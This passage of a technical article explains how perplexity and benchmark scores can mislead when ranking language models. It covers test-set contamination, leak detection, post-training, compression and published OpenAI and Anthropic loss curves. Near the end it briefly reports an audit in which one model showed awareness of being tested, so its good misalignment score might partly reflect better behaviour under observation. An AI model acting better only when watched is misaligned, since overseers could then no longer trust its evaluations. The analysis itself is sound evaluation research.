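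GPT-2's training data, WebText, excluded Wikipedia articles, but some Wikipedia text still got in from other sources. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) checked 1,000 runs of 20 words from WikiText-103, which is drawn from Wikipedia, and found 12 of them (1.2%) in WebText. Comparing GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 with that of a later model trained on Wikipedia would favor the later model.

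Like GPT-3, most current models were trained on data that includes the test text, but that doesn't mean they memorized it. Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 6.40 on WikiText-2, which is a loss of 1.86 nats per token. If it had memorized the test set, its perplexity would be close to 1.

If two models were both trained on Wikipedia, some of the resulting drop in perplexity on its text cancels when we compare them. It doesn't cancel completely if one model can memorize more or was trained on more copies of Wikipedia. The Pile, for example, includes three copies. Llama 3 8B's lead over Qwen3-14B on WikiText-2, which disappears on C4, could partly reflect such a difference. Outsiders can't check, because neither developer has published its training data.

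Developers can prevent the overlap when they train a new model. Before comparing its training data with other collections, *The Pile* removed text that shared a run of 13 words with WikiText or LAMBADA. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't help with models that are already trained.

### Leaked benchmark questions

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways benchmark questions get into training data: scraped copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce questions, instruction-tuning data with similar questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise scores.

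Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the corpus.

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
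|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.5% | 32.3% | 5.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| HumanEval | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the contaminated questions appeared with their answers in the same format as in the benchmark. Kim and colleagues searched only samples of each corpus, so their overlap figures were much lower.

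Having a test question in the training data doesn't always raise a model's score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect with 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers. Nothing in a task revealed the correct answer, so a model that hadn't seen it could only guess. Singh gave two copies of a model extra training, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on every task. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was nearly the same, 3.2 to 10.3 points.

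Singh's comparison is very clean because the copies differ systematically only in which answers they were trained on. But the extra training repeated each answer many times, just before the test. The gain could be much smaller for a question that appears once or twice among trillions of pretraining tokens.

### Leakage in current base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent Chinese base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Base models often continue with more questions in the same format. Some of these were other test-set questions that were not in the prompt. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, its options or context, and the correct answer.

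They then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Mean score | Mean with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
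| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The leakage is hard to dispute, because ERNIE wrote out test questions in their original order and reproduced a typing error from HumanEval.

The corrected ranking is less convincing because it marks leaked questions wrong, which assumes that the model couldn't have answered them without the leak. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7% because only six of the 164 problems didn't leak, and it solved all six. On OpenBookQA it correctly answered 71 of the 73 questions that didn't leak. On GSM8K it was right on about 92% of the leaked questions and 86% of the others. Some questions counted as not leaked may also have been in its training data, so even these figures could be too high. ERNIE's true rank is unclear, but its lead of about five points over the next model is not good evidence that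 it is better.

These results also differ from what one would expect from searching web crawls. Xu, Liu and colleagues found no HumanEval problems in the January 2025 crawl, but two of the four models could recite most of them. They found a third of the ARC questions in DCLM-baseline, but the four models recited almost none of them. The HumanEval problems may have come from code repositories or from files that the developers added themselves.

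Leakage also occurs in post-training. The same researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on tasks graded automatically with hidden tests. On 14.3% of the tasks, the text it generated while working on a solution included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does not report perplexity, so we can't tell from its results how many pairs of models changed order because of leakage. But a five-point gain in accuracy is about as large as the gain Huang and colleagues' line predicts for a model with 11% lower perplexity, so leakage on this scale could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models.

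### Searching the training data for exact matches

The simplest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) from the test text. This requires the training data, which most developers don't release, and a choice of n. Short runs match common phrases by accident, while long ones miss copies with small changes.

For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the test data and the training data, and flagged more than 90% of the questions in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. In every match its researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers, so the model could only have gained background knowledge. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* similarly distinguishes between finding a test input alone and finding it with its label.

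OpenAI then compared GPT-3's scores on all questions with its scores on the clean questions, which had no matches. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean questions. But a model 25 times smaller, which should memorize much less, showed a similar drop, so OpenAI suspected that the clean questions were harder.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, searches the training data for runs of eight tokens that also appear in test text. It extends each match as far as it goes, gives rare runs more weight than common ones, and removes the matching documents. Matches were rare, at 0.01% or less in 35 of the 37 datasets that had any. The paper notes that this method won't find a paraphrased or translated question.

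*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) removes training documents that overlap with perplexity test corpora rather than with benchmarks. The method stores a compact fingerprint of every test paragraph of at least 13 words and deletes any training document that contains a matching paragraph. It removed 2.753% of documents from the Pile, 0.733% from RefinedWeb and 0.010% from C4. The C4 figure is still about 36,000 documents, so a low removal rate doesn't mean that little of the test text was in the training data.

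The two rankings still disagreed after researchers removed the overlap, so contamination can't be the main reason they differ. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on different text collections with the overlap removed. Across eight benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between C4 perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.77 to 0.60. With only six models, much of this variation could be noise, and the accuracy rankings changed considerably from one checkpoint to the next.

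### Finding approximate duplicates

Exact search can miss a document that differs from the test text by a word every few lines. Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how similar two documents are without comparing them word by word:

1. Split each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both.
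2. Apply 9,000 hash functions, which turn each run into a number, and keep the smallest number from each function. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s.
3. Divide the 9,000 numbers into 450 groups of 20. Two documents are a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group, which has probability 1 − (1 − s^20)^450.
4. Compare the possible matches directly and keep those with an edit similarity above 0.8, meaning that changing one into the other takes few insertions, deletions and substitutions.

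| Similarity of the documents | Probability of a possible match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% |

The method reliably finds near-duplicate documents and rarely flags others. It requires access to the training data, and it misses a test passage inside a much longer document because the two documents have low overall similarity. If a test passage makes up a tenth of a web page, the similarity s is only about 0.1. Exact search would find that passage, so Lee and colleagues used both methods. Both usually miss paraphrases, which share few five-word sequences with the original.

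### Comparing with fresh text

If the training data are secret, an evaluator can compare a model's loss on the test corpus with its loss on new text of the same kind. Suppose two models have the losses below. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Loss on WikiText-2 | Loss on new Wikipedia articles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.80 | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 1.95 | 2.05 | 0.10 |

Model A ranks first on WikiText-2 and second on the new articles. This could be because A has memorized more of WikiText-2, or because its training data is older, which would raise its loss on the new articles. Comparing two models is still useful because any general difference in difficulty between the two texts affects both models.

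Evaluators need new text that closely resembles the old text. The changed Wikipedia passages in *TiC-LM* are one source, since their subject and style stay similar. But they contain newer facts, so the date problem remains. Comparing losses also requires the model's token probabilities.

To check a benchmark for contamination, evaluators can write new questions or alter old ones. Qin and colleagues compared models' scores on 89 programming tasks before and after another team changed the tasks' requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks could be harder, which would explain some of the drop, so the method needs a comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the originals. It can also miss contamination, since the gains in Singh's experiment remained after rewording.

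### Testing whether a model can recite the test

An evaluator can also give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a GSM8K question that includes the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." A model that completes "Jerica is" with "twice Louis' age" has very likely seen the question. Some benchmark makers add a unique string of characters to their files. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on those files.

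The continuation test in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* is stronger than a test that asks a model to complete half a question, because its prompt contains no part of the leaked questions. It doesn't require training data or token probabilities. It can produce false matches on WinoGrande, whose questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one question can write the other. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but the researchers don't count this as evidence of leakage.

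A model can pass these tests and still have seen the questions. It may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, or it may have trained on a paraphrase. Training after pretraining can also hide the signs of memorization, according to Singh. Developers can deliberately make detection harder. *Gaperon* (2025) reports an experiment on the effects of contamination that added benchmark test sets to the last stage of training for a set of French and English models and shuffled the answer options where possible.

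When the training data isn't public, these tests can therefore provide strong evidence of contamination but can't rule it out. A developer can avoid much of the problem by measuring loss on text it has never published. OpenAI did this with its own code for GPT-4.5, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

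## Reinforcement learning and compression after pretraining

Developers measure pretraining loss on a base model, but most people use a post-trained model. Post-training, especially reinforcement learning, can greatly raise accuracy, and the base model's loss doesn't reflect that gain. Many users run a compressed copy, and compression can change a model's answers while hardly changing its perplexity.

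### What reinforcement learning changes

Pretraining lowers the average of −ln q(text), where q is the probability the model gives and the average runs over text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer y to a question x, and a grader returns a reward r(x, y), for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then raises the expected reward by following the gradient

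E[ r(x, y) · ∇ ln q(y | x) ]

which makes the rewarded answers more probable. This average runs over the model's own answers, so a model can score better on it without getting any better at predicting what people write.

Suppose 90% of the web's solutions to some kind of maths problem state the answer at once, and 10% work through the steps first. A base model has learned exactly these proportions. It is right 40% of the time when it answers at once and 90% of the time when it works through the steps. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to work through the steps nearly every time.

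| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of working through the steps | 10% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 45% | 87.5% |
| Loss on web solutions, at the point where the two kinds diverge | 0.33 | 2.70 |

Accuracy nearly doubles, although the model has learned no new mathematics. The loss at that point in the text would be much higher after reinforcement learning, because the model now assigns less probability to the short solutions that web pages contain. This probably helps explain why the Qwen3 models in the earlier comparison had such high perplexity on WikiText-2 for their accuracy. OpenAI and Anthropic measure the loss of the base model, which reinforcement learning does not change.

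The example fits Raschka's description, in which pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge. The example is the simplest case, since real reinforcement learning can also build skills that the base model hardly shows.

Writing out the steps also gives the model more computation per question, which the loss doesn't measure because it scores each token from a single prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI found that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, does not lower perplexity. This is probably because reasoning can determine the answer to a maths problem but not which word someone chose to write next.

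### OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses

Developers rarely publish the losses of their best models, but two did so within two weeks of each other in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the losses of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Neither company used C4 or WikiText-2. OpenAI tested its models on a held-out part of its own code, and Anthropic also used its own data but reported losses in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

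Kaplan compared the losses with a capability score. The research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Models may reason at length before they answer, so the index measures something broader than zero-shot accuracy. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. The OpenAI figures below come from Kaplan's charts, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and by Faisal in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The last column adds Epoch AI's own scores with their 90% intervals.

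| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, probably because they started from the same base model or very similar ones. Their scores differ by 15.5 points, more than three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but the third-highest score, behind o1 and o3. Unlike GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer.

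These reversals are not noise, since Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4.5 does not overlap o1's or o3's. Epoch AI also has no stake in the argument between the two companies.

Models with similar loss differ more in score when they were released further apart. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Epoch AI scores them 126.2 and 153.3. Mowshowitz also pairs GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5, whose scores are 137.6 and 158.7.

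Anthropic's models include both kinds of case, large differences at one loss and close agreement between the rankings:

| Model | Loss on Anthropic's data | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
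| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their index scores span 10.5 points. Among the seven models from 2026, however, the model with the lower loss has the higher index score in 20 of the 21 pairs. In the other pair, Opus 5.5 scores 1.6 points higher than the unreleased August model despite its higher loss. That gap could be noise, since Epoch AI's intervals for recent models extend two or three points either way.

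The difference probably arises because Anthropic gave the 2026 models similar post-training, so they differ mainly in the quality of their base models. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, post-training improved while the base model stayed about equally good. Loss can therefore rank one developer's models from the same year very well and still fail to reflect most of the progress between years.

Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. The choice matters at the top of the scale, where Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on Epoch AI's. It is safer to compare models from the same company than to compare Claude models with OpenAI's.

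### How fast scores rise at the same loss

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make it possible to measure this effect from outside. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the perplexity of each one's base model, corrected for the tokenizer, and fitted

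ECI = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

The fit accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. The constant c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. So if two models have base models with equal loss, one released a year later will score about 7 points higher on average. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

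The release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months and did not show up in the loss. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but leaked benchmark questions would have the same effect, and the regression can't separate the two. Ivanov is also unsure whether the figure holds for the leading companies' closed models. OpenAI's history suggests that post-training's share was larger there, at least up to the end of 2025, when its models' loss had hardly moved since GPT-4.

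### Faster falls in loss without faster gains in ability

By Cotra and Denain's calculation, described earlier, OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster from February 2026 than before. The multiple could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Neither ECI nor the index from METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cotra and Denain work, shows a similar break.

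GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score on Anthropic's index is 10 points higher, which is about 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761. By this rough estimate, the score should have risen by 50 points, before counting any improvement in post-training. It rose by 27, from 149 to 176.4.

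The later fall in loss came with a much smaller gain in score than the earlier fall did. However, two models provide only weak evidence for a rate, and a point on the index may not represent the same amount of ability at 170 as at 130.

On December 5, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use a large number of output tokens. Loss measures only the first ability, while ECI and METR's index measure both because they don't limit how much a model writes. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more from better base models in 2026, the index could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped.

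OpenAI's own findings give this some support. 机器之心 reports that the range of tasks OpenAI's models can do without writing out their reasoning grows as loss falls, as expected if loss measured the ability to answer directly. That would also help explain why loss predicted accuracy so well among the base models that Huang and colleagues tested, since those models could not use long reasoning. Scoring all of OpenAI's models with the same short limit on output would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, the scores should rise above their earlier trend in early 2026. The explanation is still a hypothesis, published in a note that had less review than METR's full reports.

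OpenAI's loss may have broken from its trend because the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, then combined two years of research gains, and OpenAI quickly followed it with larger training runs on computing power it already had. This is an informed guess based on public remarks and outside estimates. If it is right, part of the fall in loss is catching up, and the rate since February is a poor guide to later years.

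Anthropic's losses fit that account fairly well, because they did not stall for as long. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Since April they have fallen at about 0.043 a year, to 0.225 for the unreleased November model. That is about twice the earlier rate, while OpenAI's rate increased seven times.

### Private code as a test set

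Measuring loss on unpublished code avoids most contamination, but nobody outside the company that holds the code can check the measurement or run another developer's model on the same code.

In Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz raises the possibility that the losses on OpenAI's curve are not corrected for a change of tokenizer. GPT-4's tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and GPT-4o's had about 200,000, and a larger vocabulary tends to make tokens longer. If the new tokens were 3% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.878 per old token, and its improvement on GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 would be about 0.03 instead of less than 0.01. A missing correction would therefore make the curve look flatter before 2025 than it was, and the later acceleration look sharper. It would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if, as is likely, they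 share a tokenizer.

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Every model predicts the same text, so some of the sampling error cancels when two models are compared, as it does when they answer the same benchmark questions. A bigger risk is that a small set covers a narrow kind of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

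Critics have also pointed out that recent models train on more code than older ones, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov's data allow a partial check, because he measured perplexity on nine datasets newer than the models' training data, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous text. The averages for the three groups agreed closely, and his result was nearly the same whichever group he used, so the choice of code over web text probably matters little for open-weight models. However, perplexities on single datasets agreed less consistently, and OpenAI's curve uses only one dataset.

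If OpenAI's programmers had used its models to write some of the test code, that could also distort the fall in loss. Later models trained on the output of earlier ones would predict that code more easily, so part of the fall would come from the similarity between the company's models.

### Whether loss can stand for ability

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about loss because Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits to loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The proposal assumes that loss ranks models by how capable they could become.

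Pachocki starts from the idea that a language model is a compressor of text. He thinks most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. Loss condenses a broad range of abilities into one number and, unlike benchmarks, does not reach a ceiling. It may also serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage he regards as potentially risky.

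As evidence for the warning, OpenAI links particular losses to particular advances. According to overfeed.news, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This limits the warning's value, because a falling loss may indicate that new abilities are coming but not which ones.

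Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it indicates a model's minimum ability but not its maximum. The models in the OpenAI table with a loss of about 0.90 score from 127 to 149, depending on what OpenAI did after pretraining. A limit on loss between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3.

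Kaplan also argues that a developer could raise its reported loss without harming the finished model. 机器之心 lists several ways to do so. A company could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) at the end of training, add a second training objective, or use a method that does not predict tokens one after another. It could also let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Customers buy the finished product and never see the base model's loss, so a worse figure would do the company almost no harm. Making a model look weaker on a capability index would require a worse product or a false report.

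Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, however capable it is otherwise. In a milder case, a model gives a probability of one in a million to tokens with a Z, which make up one token in 500. Each such token adds about 13.8 nats, so the average loss rises by nearly 0.028 nats, about the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

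Honest developers also make such choices for ordinary engineering reasons, so the same objection applies to comparisons that nobody is trying to manipulate. When two developers finish pretraining in different ways, a small difference between their losses may be a poor guide to how their finished models will perform.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit might lead companies to put heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic's automated audits scored four models from one post-training process for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. In order of increasing base model size, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so its good score could partly reflect better behaviour under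 observation.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a score measured after post-training, so he and Pachocki disagree less than it first appears. The published figures support Kaplan on the ranking of finished models. Pachocki's case is stronger for base models and for models with similar post-training, as the orderly 2026 half of Anthropic's table illustrates.

### Pruned and quantized models

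Compression comes after post-training. Pruning removes weights, usually by setting them to zero. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 different values, so rounding changes most weights slightly, which shifts the model's log-probabilities.

Researchers usually judge the damage from compression by comparing perplexity on WikiText-2 or C4 before and after. By 2023, they could remove 50% to 60% of a model's weights, or store each weight in 3 or 4 bits, with a negligible rise in perplexity. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) challenged this use of perplexity by testing compressed models on tasks that depend on knowledge. Every pruning method significantly reduced performance, sometimes with only 25% to 30% of the weights removed, and quantization did better. Yet pruned models were still good at summarizing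 and at finding information in a prompt, even with half or more of their weights removed.

This pattern suggests that pruning did more damage to stored facts than to the ability to read and write. Most tokens in ordinary prose depend on that ability, which would explain why perplexity hardly changed.

Damage that falls evenly on all predictions also affects answers sooner than perplexity. Suppose compression adds a random error, with standard deviation s, to the log-odds between two options. If the options were equally likely before compression, the expected loss on that choice rises by about s²/8. The share of questions on which the model's choice changes is roughly proportional to s. The table uses log-odds that vary across questions with a standard deviation of 2.

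| Random error in the log-odds (s) | Extra loss on an even choice | Share of answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 nats | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.005 nats | 3.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.020 nats | 6.3% |

An error of 0.2 would raise perplexity on such choices by only 0.5%, but it would change about 32 answers in 1,000. Some become right and others wrong, so the score changes much less, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points on 1,000 questions. This alone can easily make two compressed versions of a model swap ranks on a benchmark.

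Compression causes a large, consistent loss of accuracy only when it damages particular abilities. The clearest recent example is Xu and colleagues' FLAP model, which had lower perplexity than the Wanda model but scored 13 points lower on OpenBookQA. Both models were trained further after pruning, which directly lowers the training loss but restores a skill only to the extent that the training text exercises it.

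The eight pruned models from that study also show that the relationship between perplexity and accuracy changes after compression. The best and worst of them on WikiText-2 had perplexities of 7.97 and 9.41, a difference of 0.166 nats per token, or roughly 0.053 bits per byte at about 4.5 bytes per token. On the line through Huang and colleagues' uncompressed models, a gap of that size corresponds to about 7.5 points of accuracy, but the two pruned models differed by 2.1 points. The benchmarks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a line fitted to models of different sizes can't predict how much accuracy a model loses when pruning raises its perplexity.

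The sample text used to calibrate a compression method can also bias the comparison. A method calibrated on WikiText preserves the predictions that matter most on WikiText, so it has an advantage in WikiText-2 perplexity over a method calibrated on C4. That advantage may not extend to benchmark questions.

Longer answers make small amounts of damage more serious. Suppose compression causes a model to make an occasional decisive error that it doesn't notice. The table gives the share of answers that would contain at least one:

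| Decisive errors | Extra loss if each costs 7 nats | 200-token answer | 2,000-token answer | 20,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 tokens | 0.00007 nats | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 tokens | 0.0007 nats | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1 in 2,000 tokens | 0.0035 nats | 10% | 63% | over 99% |

Even the highest error rate would raise perplexity by only 0.35%. Scores on a benchmark that uses the likelihood of a short label would barely change, but a model that reasons for thousands of tokens would fail most of its problems. Reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes, so the real failure rates would be lower.

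This and the extra arithmetic may explain why WikiText perplexity ranked Ye and colleagues' quantized models correctly for tasks scored by likelihood but not for long generated answers.

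## What to report besides one perplexity figure

A perplexity figure alone doesn't show why one model beat another. The winner may predict text better, but it may also have shorter tokens, training data that resemble the test corpus, or training data that contain it. An evaluator can rule out most of these explanations with little extra work, since much of the table below consists of settings they already chose or numbers from the same run.

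| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Bits per byte, with the name of the tokenizer and the token count | A model looks worse only because its tokens are longer |
| Window length and overlap, start token, treatment of line breaks | Readers compare figures that differ by 15% because of the settings |
| Loss on each kind of text separately | A model ranks first only because its training text resembles one corpus |
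| Version and date of each corpus, and the number of documents | Readers compare different samples of C4, or overlook the age of the text |
| Loss on text newer than every model's training data | A model gets credit for text it has memorized |
| A search for test text in the training data, with the method | Overlap goes unnoticed in the older corpora |
| Base and post-trained models in separate tables | Post-training raises accuracy and loss together, which looks like a rank reversal |
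| Accuracy, with the number of questions and the standard error | Readers mistake a chance gap for a real one |
| Accuracy with at least two prompt formats | The order of the models depends on how one prompt presents the options |
| Likelihood of the correct answer, where accuracy is near chance | Models that are all guessing look equally good |

There is no standard reporting format yet. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

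*Byte Language Models* illustrates why an evaluator should state formatting choices. One of the models it compares, H-Net, had its highest losses on five characters: the tab, two line-ending characters and the two curly brackets. H-Net was trained on FineWeb-Edu, whose makers used C4's rule of dropping any page with a curly bracket. The researchers suspect that H-Net had rarely seen these characters. They excluded all five, only 1.5% of the test text, when they compared how the models' losses were distributed.

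The same paper shows why it helps to report loss and accuracy together. It gives loss in bits per byte on 18,523 documents, from sources including C4, WikiText-103, Reddit and academic papers, and average accuracy on 21 groups of questions. Models that read single bytes had a lower loss than ordinary models of the same size. Running the text through an ordinary model's layers four times closed most of that gap, and these models were then more accurate than the byte models at every size. The byte models still had the lower loss, so a reader who saw only the loss would have preferred them.

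The safest fresh text is documents published after the newest model's release, because the release date is public and a stated training cutoff can be wrong. For models with long contexts, the evaluator should add a measure such as LongPPL, which counts only the tokens that depend on the long context. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a related measure, "masked perplexity", which counts only tokens that are difficult to learn. For post-trained models, the evaluator should report accuracy, the limit on answer length and perhaps a broad score such as the ECI, but should not rank them by their loss on web text.

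### Paloma

*Paloma: A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson et al., 2023) replaces one perplexity figure with many. The benchmark has 16 sources divided into 546 domains, such as a single subreddit or one field of science.

| Purpose | Sources | Domains | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test corpora | C4, the English part of mC4 (a later, multilingual C4), WikiText-103, Penn Treebank, RedPajama, RefinedWeb, Dolma | 18 | 14.1 million |
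| Narrow domains | Academic papers by field, Wikipedia by topic, the largest websites in C4, 100 subreddits, 100 programming languages | 515 | 102.1 million |
| Differences between dialects | Tweets in African American and White-aligned English | 2 | 1.4 million |
| Fringe communities | Manosphere forums, Gab, 4chan | 11 | 6.0 million |

The Paloma benchmark uses at least 100,000 tokens per domain, a minimum chosen by drawing 20 samples of each of several sizes from C4 and measuring how much perplexity varied between them. It takes the same amount of text from each domain so that rare ones are represented. It scores each document alone, because a model that reads several joined documents can use one to predict the next. Where tokenizers differ, it uses bits per byte. The calculation counts only one way of splitting the text into tokens, but earlier measurements cited in the paper found that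 the resulting error is typically below 0.5%.

Paloma also requires researchers to clean their training data with the paragraph filter described earlier. The filter skips code because short lines recur so often there. It tends to delete long, much-quoted documents, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, so Magnusson and colleagues advise developers of real products to use it with caution.

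In one comparison, six 1-billion-parameter models each trained on about 150 billion tokens, and only the corpus differed. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on the academic papers in RedPajama. That is a loss of 12.9 nats per token, worse than guessing at random from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Its perplexity was only 14 on the academic papers in Dolma, which come in a cleaner form. RedPajama's papers are full of LaTeX, a typesetting code that scientists use, and C4's rule against curly brackets had probably kept almost all LaTeX out of the model's training data.

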